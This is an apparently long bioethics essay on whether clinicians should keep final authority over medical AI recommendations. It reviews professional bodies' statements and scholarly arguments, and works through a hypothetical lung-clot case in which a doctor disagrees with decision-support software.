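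Guidelines are an imperfect precedent for two reasons. A doctor can read a guideline, look up the trials behind it and see that they excluded patients like hers, but she often can't do this with an AI model. Guidelines also came largely from other doctors. Freidson later argued that such changes move control from ordinary practitioners to an elite within the profession, so that medicine as a whole keeps its autonomy while its members lose some of theirs. A system built by a technology company moves some of that control outside the profession. This may explain why medical associations that publish guidelines for their own members resist autonomous AI, although it doesn't show that patients would do worse with it.

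### Autonomy as a means to the patient's good

Funer and Wiesing start from the question of why a doctor should have any freedom of judgement in the first place. They answer in three steps:

1. Medicine exists to promote the patient's health and well-being, with respect for the patient's autonomy and rights.
2. General rules can't cover every patient's circumstances and wishes, so a doctor who serves this purpose must sometimes depart from them.
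3. To do that, she must be free to judge the individual case without interference from people whose reasons aren't medical.

A doctor therefore has professional autonomy only as far as she uses it for the patient's good. A patient, by contrast, may refuse an operation for a bad reason or none, because it is his life. When R16 in Ghent wished always to do "what I want", R16 claimed a freedom that on this account only patients have.

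Funer and Wiesing accept that doctors have no ground left for objecting to a limit on their discretion if something else serves patients better. They even think that using the better means could be a duty. Where people make better decisions for patients with an AI tool than without it, a doctor has no right to ignore the tool. Funer and Wiesing mention that the fair use of scarce resources might also justify limits, but set that question aside.

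This version of the role-based reason depends on evidence, because its second step assumes that doctors who are free to depart from general rules will mostly do so in the right cases. If they spoil more good recommendations than they correct bad ones, and the errors are equally harmful, their freedom defeats its purpose. The doctor's claim to control therefore depends on the same studies as the claim that she knows better.

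Funer and Wiesing conclude that developers should design medical AI to promote or at least maintain doctors' professional autonomy. That follows only as long as this autonomy remains the best means to the patient's good. If a trial found that an AI system working alone served patients better than a doctor who reviewed its output, by that standard the system would be preferable. They don't follow their argument quite this far. They treat it as agreed that a human must remain the decision-maker, and they compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't.

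No such trial exists for most decisions, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A defender of doctors' discretion can argue that they should keep it until someone shows that another arrangement is better. A critic can answer that this argument makes their discretion conditional on its being helpful, and that doctors should have to show that it is. Caution favours the defender when an error could be fatal and nobody has tested the AI system on such patients. It supports the defender much less when the system has a long record on a routine task and the doctor's own record is unknown.

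Patients' wishes also count, so doctors keep one ground for control that outcome studies can't remove. A patient may want her own doctor to decide even after hearing that the software does slightly better on average. The World Medical Association's 2025 statement on AI supports this choice by giving patients the right, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. But this right belongs to the patient, and another patient could use the same freedom to prefer the software, although the association lists no matching right to do without the physician.

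### Information, competence and voluntariness

A patient's consent means little if she doesn't know what she is agreeing to, can't understand it or has no real choice. Funer and Wiesing argue that similar conditions apply to a doctor's autonomy when using AI.

A doctor who uses an AI tool needs information about it, starting with an independent evaluation of the tool and the data behind it. If the data leave out a group of patients, the tool's recommendations may harm them. The doctor doesn't have to understand how the system reached every recommendation, since evidence-based medicine already accepts treatments because they work. But an explanation can help her notice that the data represent her patient's group badly. Funer and Wiesing cite an argument by Amann and colleagues that developers who could explain a system's outputs but don't are knowingly weakening doctors' ability to catch its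 mistakes.

Competence means being able to use this information. The doctor has to weigh a recommendation against guidelines and her own training, combine it with what the patient wants, and explain the result to the patient. Funer and Wiesing, drawing on Sand and colleagues, list skills that include reporting a tool's error rates, recognising a reasonable output, monitoring outputs over time and being aware of how the tool affects one's own abilities. A doctor who lacks these skills may end up imposing the system's recommendation on a patient who would have chosen differently.

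Voluntariness is the hardest condition to secure, because a doctor can lose it without anyone ordering her to do anything. Funer and Wiesing warn that recommendations may become "quasi-commands" if doctors fear the legal consequences of not following them. Understaffing can have the same effect if it leaves doctors no time to review recommendations, as can payment rules that make the review unprofitable.

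BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she orders a biopsy, the patient may go through an unnecessary procedure. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer. She is formally free to do either, but ordering the biopsy is much safer for her.

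Funer and Wiesing want hospitals to give doctors more time and better information, and to protect those who override the AI in good faith. They object to designs that require a doctor to review the AI's output but demand more of her than she can do. When a hospital can't or won't meet these conditions, though, their account gives it little reason to insist on the doctor's approval, because a freedom she can't use doesn't help the patient.

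### Owning the risk

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the clinician's role with an argument that seems to depend less on evidence. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They grant that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases.

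Parsons and Rodman argue that the choice of what to do next has no single correct answer, so someone has to choose which risks this patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, and many patients have other illnesses, circumstances or goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, "and someone must answer for that deviation". They assign that responsibility to the clinician, who owns the risk of acting under uncertainty. AI can supply better information for the decision but can't take responsibility for what follows.

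Part of the argument for clinician control rests on knowledge of the patient. An AI system that had information about the patient's goals and circumstances might itself recommend the right departures from guidelines. UVA Research News reports the view that doctors can't delegate this work to AI however accurate its diagnoses become, but accurate diagnosis isn't the same as choosing treatment well. If a system became good at both, the claim about clinicians' ownership of the decision would remain.

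Parsons and Rodman support that claim partly by describing how accountability affects decisions. They write that a clinician who knows she will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". When she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

Whether having something to lose improves a doctor's decisions is an empirical question. It can make her careful, but it can also lead her to protect herself instead of the patient, as Huang and colleagues suspected of doctors in Singapore. The argument that a doctor will have to see the patient again fits a family doctor better than a radiologist or an emergency physician, who may never do so.

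Accountability may also matter apart from its effects. A patient injured by a treatment may want someone to explain why it seemed right, admit a mistake and apologise. He might reasonably feel wronged if nobody could, even if doing so wouldn't improve any decisions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't foresee what the machines will do and so can't fairly take all the blame. Putting a doctor in charge seems to close this gap.

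Closing it this way may lead to more wrong decisions. In an earlier example, a clinician reviewing a system that was right 95 percent of the time added a net 3 or 4 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. If accountability alone justifies her role, those patients receive wrong decisions so that all 1,000 have someone who answers for theirs. Many people would accept this if the errors led to repeated blood tests, but fewer would if they led to deaths. The extra errors are worth accepting only if nobody can answer for a decision without having made it.

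### Answering without deciding

In medicine, some people already answer for decisions they didn't make. If a junior doctor treats a patient overnight and the treatment goes wrong, the senior doctor in charge is also accountable, even though she didn't hear about it until morning. This is fair because she decided what the junior could do alone, was available by telephone and can change the arrangement.

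A hospital can have much the same relationship to software. It chooses the system, decides what the system may do unattended, monitors the results and can switch it off. Suppose it lets software discharge pneumonia patients, and the 79-year-old woman who couldn't get her antibiotics returns gravely ill. The hospital can explain that its procedure didn't include a question about access to a pharmacy, apologise, compensate her and add the question. This may help the next patient more than one doctor resolving to be more careful.

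Parsons and Rodman contrast a clinician with "a system with nothing to lose", but the hospitals and developers behind the system can lose money, patients and their reputations. The developer is also best placed to correct a fault for everyone at once, but it can't easily answer for how a hospital uses its product. For example, the developer of the pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients could answer for the forecast, but if a hospital used that forecast to decide whom to send home, the hospital would have to answer for doing so.

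One serious objection to leaving accountability with organisations is that the committee that bought the system, the company that built it and the manager who set its limits can each blame the others. The patient may then find nobody who will accept responsibility. A hospital could reduce this problem by making one person, such as its medical director, accountable for everything the software does there.

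The other objection is that an organisation can usually justify only a policy. That may be enough in an ordinary case, where the patient received the treatment that does best for people like him. But if his treatment departed from the standard because of his own goals and fears, a proper answer has to explain why the departure was right for him. Someone who talked with him and made the choice can explain that, but a medical director who never met him can't.

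The argument from accountability is strongest for departures from the standard answer, which is where Parsons and Rodman begin. It gives a clinician good grounds for making those decisions herself, including when she has to override a recommendation to do so. For routine recommendations, it requires an answerable person or body with the power to set limits and stop the system, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve each recommendation.

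### When the clinician only signs

Hospitals often try to secure accountability by requiring a clinician's signature. A doctor covering a ward at the end of the day might open 30 discharge orders prepared by software, glance at each and sign them all. He has something to lose, since a patient could sue him. But Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician truly owns a decision only if he also reasons about it, and this doctor has not reasoned about the orders he signed.

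An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians' commentary, makes the same complaint about the routine of "Click. Review. Sign." A system can't hold a licence or testify in court, so accountability passes quietly to the person who signs, although "passive review is not the same as owning the reasoning". Under the World Medical Association's International Code, physicians must certify only what they have personally verified. If that standard also applied to orders drafted by software, the covering doctor could not honestly have signed many of the 30.

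The signature can even do harm. It leads the patient to believe that a doctor has considered her case when none has, and it lets the hospital blame the doctor for a failure he had little chance to prevent. Researchers quoted by Medical Economics say doctors face a "no-win" scenario when they bear full accountability for tools they may not understand. One of them, Christopher Myers, compares this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

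A doctor can own a decision without working everything out again. Like the German students who favoured relying on a tested tool, she might tell a patient, "I followed it because it has the best record for this condition, and I checked that nothing about you made it unsuitable." This is an adequate answer because she decided to rely on the system and can defend doing so. But the hospital could cite the tool's record just as well for all such patients. The doctor adds something of her own only by checking whether this patient is an exception, which takes time with the patient or at least with the notes.

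### What professional bodies claim

The International Code of Medical Ethics doesn't mention AI, but it requires physicians to exercise independent professional judgement, to take responsibility for their individual medical decisions and not to change a sound judgement "on the basis of instructions contrary to medical considerations". The last requirement protects a doctor whose manager tells her to discharge a patient because the hospital needs the bed. Whether it also protects her from a well-tested AI recommendation is much less clear, because the evidence behind the recommendation is itself a medical consideration.

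The World Medical Association justifies clinical independence mainly by the quality of care. Its *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2018), on which its later statement on AI relies, calls professional autonomy essential for high-quality health care and accepts professional standards and the evidence base as limits on it. This is close to Funer and Wiesing's position. But the declaration also bases autonomy on rank, since it forbids other members of a care team to interfere with the autonomy of the physician who takes ultimate responsibility.

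In its 2025 statement on AI, the association goes further, saying that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". It also wants developers, health care organisations and physicians to share liability in proportion to their roles, so that it doesn't fall on a single actor by default. These positions are compatible if final responsibility is a professional duty and liability determines who pays. Physicians would then keep the authority that goes with final responsibility while sharing liability with others. This may be fair, because developers cause some errors, but it weakens the argument that doctors must decide because they alone bear the consequences.

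Final authority need not belong to physicians alone. In May 2026 the World Medical Association led a joint statement by the World Health Professions Alliance on behalf of dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. The statement, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), calls for "licensed health professionals" to retain final clinical authority. The association's own statement, however, reserves that authority for "a licensed physician—rather than any user".

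The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, recommended in a 2024 policy paper that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decision-making of physicians and other clinicians, and that developers should be accountable for how their models perform. Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024) discusses that paper. The College published a further paper in August 2026. Its press release (ACP, 2026) describes AI as a support for the relationship between patient and physician and says doctors should preserve their judgement. According to epocrates, the paper's guideposts are relationality, self-governance and competence, and it appeals to medicine's "societally granted privilege of self-regulation". That privilege belongs to the profession collectively, and if society granted it, society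 can also change its terms.

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association voted that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously. The association's reason was largely that physicians know their patients. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs" (*AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, Physicians Practice, 2026). The delegates also opposed insurers' use of AI in place of physicians to review whether a treatment qualifies for coverage. Patients have an interest in that demand because a wrong refusal can deprive them of treatment.

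In August the association published its framework for the physician's role, with support from the Digital Medicine Society, an organisation that promotes digital health. The American Medical Association lists five "enduring responsibilities":

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgement
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
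- advancing the profession

The main grounds for control are trust, judgement and accountability. The association accepts that individual tasks will change and some may pass to other professionals, patients or technology, but it wants physicians to help decide which. It says physicians' responsibilities should stay the same however the technology evolves.

The framework's subtitle is "An Enduring Scope of Practice". In American health policy, "scope of practice" usually means the work the law allows each profession to do, and the association has long campaigned against letting nurse practitioners treat patients without a doctor's supervision. It argues that doctors have far more training. A 2018 Cochrane review of randomised trials concluded that trained nurses in primary care probably achieve health outcomes similar to or better than doctors'. The association's opposition to unsupervised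 nurse practitioners somewhat supports the suspicion that evidence about outcomes wouldn't easily persuade it to give up supervision of AI.

The framework's preparation also suggests that its conclusion was settled in advance. The first objective in the agenda for a May meeting, DiMe's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026), was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities", which assumes that such responsibilities exist. The agenda lists 17 people to give opening remarks and describes one of them as a patient expert. In the companion document, *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, the AMA asks policymakers and insurers to support "physician-led care".

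When Owens asked Whyte about the *JAMA* essay's case for autonomous AI, Whyte questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, and called medicine "an art". If he means that medicine includes comforting patients, persuading them and choosing between risks, studies of diagnosis leave out much of it. But he would still have to show that doctors do these things better than AI, or that patients want a doctor to do them. Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people today probably wouldn't, though some might change their minds if the model proved more likely to keep them alive.

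Both associations justify physicians' final say largely by its benefit to patients, but they expect it to last whatever studies find and name no result that would lead them to give it up. To test that benefit, hospitals would have to record when physicians override AI and what happens next. The World Medical Association supports tracking how recommendations relate to final decisions. It also wants hospitals to use data that identify individual clinicians only for purposes those clinicians have agreed to, and never to penalise them. Doctors may report their mistakes more honestly under such a rule, but a hospital that found one doctor's overrides repeatedly harming patients would need other evidence to discipline her.

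## What medical ethics says when clinician and AI disagree

A doctor who disagrees with an AI recommendation has to act before anyone knows who is right. Writers on medical ethics have variously proposed that she defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another doctor. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, apply all three proposals to one hypothetical patient and conclude that none works as a general rule.

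### A small clot and a history of bleeding

A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the stomach or gut before. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in one of the smaller arteries.

Acute pulmonary embolism kills as many as 30 percent of untreated patients. Doctors usually give an anticoagulant (a "blood thinner") such as heparin, which stops clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. When the clot is this small and the patient bleeds easily, it may be safer to give nothing and watch closely. Research is mixed, and guidelines allow doctors to use their judgment.

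The hospital in the story uses a fictional decision support system called PE-TER, which has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. It can recommend close monitoring, a short course of anticoagulant, a full dose, or a stronger drug that dissolves clots. For this patient it recommends the full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers monitoring. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them.

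Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean only that the software's output differs from what the clinician would do. They don't assume that the software has beliefs.

### What the doctor and the software differ over

Parker can see how ill the patient looks, while PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan. PE-TER may also misuse the data it has. Pozzi and colleagues describe it as comparing this patient with other stable and generally healthy people, who did best on the full dose. That is an odd comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If Parker discovered it, she would have a good reason to reject the recommendation, whatever she thought about the authority of AI. But the more kinds of data a system uses, the harder it is for her to notice such problems.

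Even with the same facts about the patient, the doctor and the software could disagree over what the research shows about small clots. From the studies, one might estimate the risk of another dangerous clot at 2 percent and the other at 6 percent.

They could also share the same forecast and weigh the risks differently. Suppose everyone accepts these invented figures for 100 patients like this one:

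| Treatment | Dangerous clots | Major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| Short course | 2 | 3 |
| Full dose | 1 | 6 |

If a clot is less bad than a bleed, monitoring does the least harm. The short course is best if a clot is between one and three times as bad as a bleed, and the full dose is best if a clot is more than three times as bad. A doctor who thinks a bleed is worse than a clot will therefore choose monitoring, while software whose designers counted a clot as four times as bad as a bleed will recommend the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both choices are cautious, since monitoring guards against bleeding and the full dose guards against clots.

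*Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, similarly distinguishes getting the facts wrong from evaluating them differently. A system can get all the facts right and still promote values that the doctor using it doesn't hold.

Finally, the patient's wishes may settle the matter without changing anyone's view of the risks. A patient might accept that the full dose is the safest option and still refuse it because of how the drug made them feel last time.

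### Deferring to the system

The argument for deferring to AI is based on knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch start from how doctors defer to one another. A general practitioner who can't interpret an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and is more often right. They argue that if an AI system surpasses the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should treat the system as the expert.

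They say this duty holds only "everything being equal", and only for systems that outperform the best practitioners, which they assume future systems will do. They allow that a doctor might have practical know-how that nobody can program, or that a patient might have a right to refuse AI-assisted treatment. They also see AI as an aid, so doctor and patient can look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's values.

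Bjerring and Busch mainly want to show what would be lost if doctors deferred to AI. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor uses a neural network to rank treatments for an aggressive breast cancer. The network gives removing both breasts the best chance of success and the hormone treatment she would prefer a poor one. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each, but nobody can tell her why the treatment she wants scores so badly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make a properly informed decision. They leave open whether medicine should give up some accuracy or some of its ideal of shared decisions.

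Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, suggests that rigorously validating a model can help provide the explanation that a patient's autonomy requires. Mary's doctor could tell her how often the network had been right about women like her. Bjerring and Busch think opaque AI differs even from a drug that works for unknown reasons, because a doctor can at least describe the people in the drug's trials. But a hospital can also describe the patients on whom it tested a network, even if nobody can interpret the network's variables, so the difference is smaller than they suggest. Mary would still not learn why hormone treatment is likely to fail in her case.

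In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. Philosophers call a dispute between equally competent parties "peer disagreement". Grote and Berens write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also say that the dermatologist can hardly judge how much weight its answer deserves without knowing how it reached that answer. They conclude more generally that algorithms involve trade-offs in both knowledge and ethics, and don't simply improve doctors' decisions. *The Deception of Certainty*, which takes up their argument, questions whether such disagreements will be common.

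Neither argument requires Parker to give the full dose. PE-TER is only about as good as a clinician, so the duty that Bjerring and Busch describe doesn't arise. Grote and Berens's argument fits the case better, but in their example a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same lesion, whereas Parker has seen and spoken to the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues object more generally that defenders of deference are too quick to treat an AI that performs well as an expert. They say that published claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one of the things that matter when choosing a treatment. They also complain that Bjerring and Busch treat a doctor's tacit knowledge as an excuse for disobeying the system. A defender can reply that a doctor who departs from the more reliable source ought to have a better reason than a hunch.

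If Parker and the software are about equally good at estimating risk, she could also combine their estimates. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales the result. If Parker estimates the risk of a dangerous clot at 2 percent and PE-TER's estimate is 6 percent, the combined estimate is 4 percent. This may well improve the forecast, but it doesn't measure how bad a clot is compared with a bleed.

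### Overruling it

The main argument for overruling PE-TER is that Parker's role requires her to explain her decision to the patient, so she should act on reasons she can give. She can explain monitoring by pointing to the small clot and the earlier bleeding. If she gives the full dose against her own judgement, she can cite only PE-TER's record.

A knowledge-based argument supports the same conclusion. If Parker can't verify how PE-TER reached its recommendation, she can't tell whether the recommendation is one of its errors, but she can at least recheck her own reasoning and ask a colleague to criticise it.

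Both arguments support giving clinicians the power to overrule AI, but neither establishes when they should use it. A clinician's inability to check a recommendation is not evidence that it is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues find the same gap in official guidance. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline from 2025, calls for people to be able to overrule AI predictions "when necessary" but doesn't specify when that is. A clinician who simply distrusts software could follow such a rule and still reject good advice.

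*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, found that clinicians were usually wrong when they overruled an AI. They diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 95.9 percent of the time. In the 104 where they rejected it, they were right only 31.7 percent of the time. Even professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. These clinicians had only the images, so they couldn't use the kind of knowledge that Parker has, and the AI may also have been wrong in some of the rejected cases. Still, the results are a reason for doctors to be cautious about overruling software when both have analysed the same image.

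Pozzi and colleagues also cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, that seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They chose it because similar cases in medicine are poorly documented. It is a weak parallel to the lung clot case, because whether a track is clear is a matter of fact and guests don't differ over how much they mind a collision.

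A more careful version of the overruling view includes the missing criterion. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that an automated system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons. On this view, Parker should overrule PE-TER if its recommendation doesn't account for the patient's fear of bleeding, but not merely because she would have chosen differently. Pozzi and colleagues accept that this version is compatible with their own position.

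Their remaining objection is that overruling PE-TER means rejecting its recommendation entirely. Parker might instead prescribe a short course in light of PE-TER's output, as a compromise between the two original plans. But a doctor with the final say can change a recommendation as well as reject it, and the guidance they quote doesn't forbid compromise.

### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement": if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge, she must get a second opinion from another physician. They reason that two physicians can exchange reasons, which may improve what each of them knows, and can share responsibility for the result. They think a physician can do neither on equal terms with a machine.

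A physician who wants to avoid the extra work could change her diagnosis to match the machine's. Kempt and Nagel raise this worry and answer that hospitals can rely partly on physicians' ethics and partly on the system's design. For example, a purely reactive system could withhold its diagnosis until the physician had committed to hers.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a lung clot can't wait while doctors confer. That would be decisive if the patient were collapsing, but Parker thinks her patient is stable enough to go without treatment, so she probably has time to call a colleague. Their stronger objection is that the colleague might recommend the clot-dissolving drug, which would leave Parker with three opinions and no rule for choosing among them.

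One problem is that Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses, and Pozzi and colleagues extend it to treatment. A second doctor can help settle whether the scan shows a clot. But if the dispute is over how much worse a clot is than a bleed, she mostly adds her own view, and the patient's view is the one that matters.

The rule also treats agreement as harmless. In a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand examine the extra burden of proof that the rule puts on a physician who disagrees with the AI. A physician and an AI can also agree and both be wrong, perhaps for different reasons. Researchers call this "false confirmation", and it is dangerous because it makes the physician more confident in her mistake. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would trust or rely on the AI if it confirmed what they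 already thought.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI system is stronger evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree they are right about 94 percent of the time. If they always err on the same cases, for example because the same blurred scans mislead them both, their agreement adds nothing and they are still right only 80 percent of the time. Kempt and Nagel could therefore defend treating agreement differently from disagreement where the doctor and the system use different evidence. Where both read the same image, a hospital would be wise to send a sample of the agreed cases to a second doctor too.

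### Using the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules make the same mistake of trying to end the disagreement by deciding who has authority. Their definition of authority is a strong one, borrowed from the philosopher Arnon Keren, in which an authority's statement gives you a reason to disregard your other evidence. They argue that neither Parker nor PE-TER deserves such authority, because Parker should consider the system's output in the context of everything else she knows, and the system can't contribute much if she may simply ignore it.

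They think she should treat the disagreement as a sign that the case is uncertain. She might suspend judgement, repeat a test, look for new evidence or revise her view of how serious the condition is. She could also postpone treatment, change the dose, choose a different treatment or refer the patient to another specialist. In the lung-clot case, they suggest she might settle on the short course. They conclude that medicine shouldn't have a standard protocol for such disagreements, because the sources vary too much and both sides may be wrong.

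This advice is useful because the source of a disagreement often suggests the next step. If Parker and PE-TER differ over the facts, she can check them. In a 2021 guideline, the American College of Chest Physicians suggests monitoring patients with such small clots if they have no clot in the large leg veins and a low risk of another. An ultrasound scan can check the legs quickly and safely. If it finds a clot, Parker has a strong reason to move towards PE-TER's recommendation. If it doesn't, her own plan looks better. If they differ over how to weigh the risks, more scans won't help and she should talk to the patient.

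*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, from 2026, asked cardiologists what they would do if AI contradicted their judgement about whether a patient had coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more tests, and many said they would seek a second opinion or advice. They may act differently on a busy day. Extra tests can also do harm. For example, another CT scan of the lungs would need a contrast dye, which may be risky for someone with diseased kidneys.

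But the account no longer helps if the disagreement remains after the checks are complete. Parker can't stay neutral by suspending judgement about treatment, because leaving the patient untreated is the option Parker already preferred. A compromise, here the short course, isn't automatically safer either. On the invented figures, if the patient thinks a clot is half as bad as a bleed, monitoring leads to 3 units of harm per 100 patients and the short course to 4. The short course is right only for someone who weighs the two harms in a certain way, and being halfway between two opinions doesn't justify it.

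In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma say it is an open question which disagreements doctors need to resolve. Pozzi and colleagues also leave detailed criteria to later research. Until those criteria exist, hospitals will still need a default for cases in which time runs out, and that default will be one of the rules these researchers criticise.

### Whose values the recommendation contains

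The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a different worry in *Computer knows best?* (2019). She argued that if software's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could slide back towards paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. A ranking needs a measure of what counts as better, such as how long patients live. Some patients would rather have a shorter life with less suffering, so the top-ranked treatment may not be the best one for them.

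Publishing the system's goal would help, but only up to a point. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who will accept the discomfort of chemotherapy if it lets her live to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, has a system trained to maximise years of life, which he might expect to suit her. Yet it could recommend palliative care, perhaps because it estimates that even chemotherapy wouldn't give her enough time. Bob can't tell from the system's goal alone whether to follow the recommendation. If he defers to the system because its goal matches Alice's values, or ignores it because the goal doesn't, he may be deciding for her without knowing which treatment serves her purpose.

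McDougall's worry also applies to Parker. If one of Parker's patients bled to death last month, she may now fear bleeding more than her current patient does. Her recommendation to monitor then contains a fixed value judgement, which may be harder to detect than the software's because she may not know she has made it. The software's designers can at least write down how many bleeds they counted as equal to one clot, and a hospital can change that number.

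For this reason, McDougall thought AI could improve on current practice. She called for "value-flexible" systems that respond to the patient's own values and goals. Given the figures in the table, such a system would base its recommendation on how the patient feels about a clot compared with a bleed. A patient who had never thought about it might need to talk it through first.

### When the patient should decide

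If the patient understands the risks and refuses anticoagulants, that refusal overrides PE-TER's recommendation, and it would override Parker's too if Parker came to favor the drugs. The patient's choice should also prevail when the dispute is over how to weigh clots against bleeds, because neither long experience nor a large data set shows how much this patient should mind each of them.

Disputes about the facts are harder. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between two rival authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either. A patient can't settle whether the risk of a clot is 2 or 6 percent, for example, because the risk doesn't depend on preferences. But the patient can still choose without knowing which figure is right. Parker can explain that the estimates differ and ask whether the patient would want treatment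 even if the lower one were correct. If the patient would make the same choice at either figure, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If not, the patient may reasonably ask which source has been right more often.

None of this can happen unless Parker mentions the disagreement. Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether patients should hear about such disagreements, and note that agreement among experts tends to increase trust. The American College of Physicians' guidance, as epocrates reports it, leans towards telling patients about the use of AI in general. The reason to speak is more specific in the lung-clot case, because a patient who hears only "I suggest we keep an eye on it" doesn't know that a well-tested system recommended the opposite, and might want to know why. But telling the patient doesn't excuse a hospital that uses a poor system. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure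 as Absolution in Medicine*, want to keep respect for a patient's autonomy separate from the duties to benefit patients and treat them fairly.

Some patients will prefer the AI's advice. In a 2026 experiment, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, people chose between hypothetical medical visits. They were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was involved, 24.8 points more likely if the AI performed as well as a specialist, and 32.5 points more likely if it performed better than specialists. People generally wanted a clinician involved, but they cared at least as much about how well the AI performed.

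Suppose the 75-year-old hears both recommendations and asks for the full dose. Parker should find out why. If the patient believes computers don't make mistakes, Parker should explain that PE-TER is about as reliable as a clinician and may have compared the patient with healthier people. If the patient still wants the full dose, perhaps because a brother died of a lung clot, Parker has little ground for refusing. Guidelines allow the treatment, and her objection rests largely on a fear of bleeding that the patient has considered and doesn't share. On the view that doctors have professional autonomy only for the patient's good, that autonomy gives Parker no right to insist on her own weighing of the risks.

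Parker's position would be different if PE-TER had recommended the clot-dissolving drug and the patient wanted it. Doctors normally keep this drug for much more dangerous clots, and it could cause a fatal bleed. A patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to receive any treatment they request. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, says in *Decision making and consent* (2020) that a doctor shouldn't provide treatment that she thinks wouldn't serve the patient's needs. She should explain her reasons and tell the patient about the right to a second opinion. Parker could refuse on that basis whether the request came from PE-TER's recommendation or from the patient's own reading.

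## Whether clinicians can exercise the control they ask for

Parker could disagree with PE-TER about the lung clot because she had seen the patient and had her own plan. Another doctor might read the recommendation first, at the end of a long shift, and find it plausible. That doctor would have the same authority to overrule it but might never think to do so.

Much of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, concerns people in this second doctor's position. A hospital policy can give her the final say, but to use it she has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, understand the error well enough to choose something better, and act before the patient comes to harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise say that a person can intervene only if she can recognise when to act and has the power to do it. They warn that badly designed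 oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### From doing the work to watching it

The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a computer carries out a task while a person plans it, instructs the computer, monitors it, steps in when necessary and learns from the results. When software drafts discharge orders for a doctor to approve, she monitors and steps in, but somebody else did the planning and instructing.

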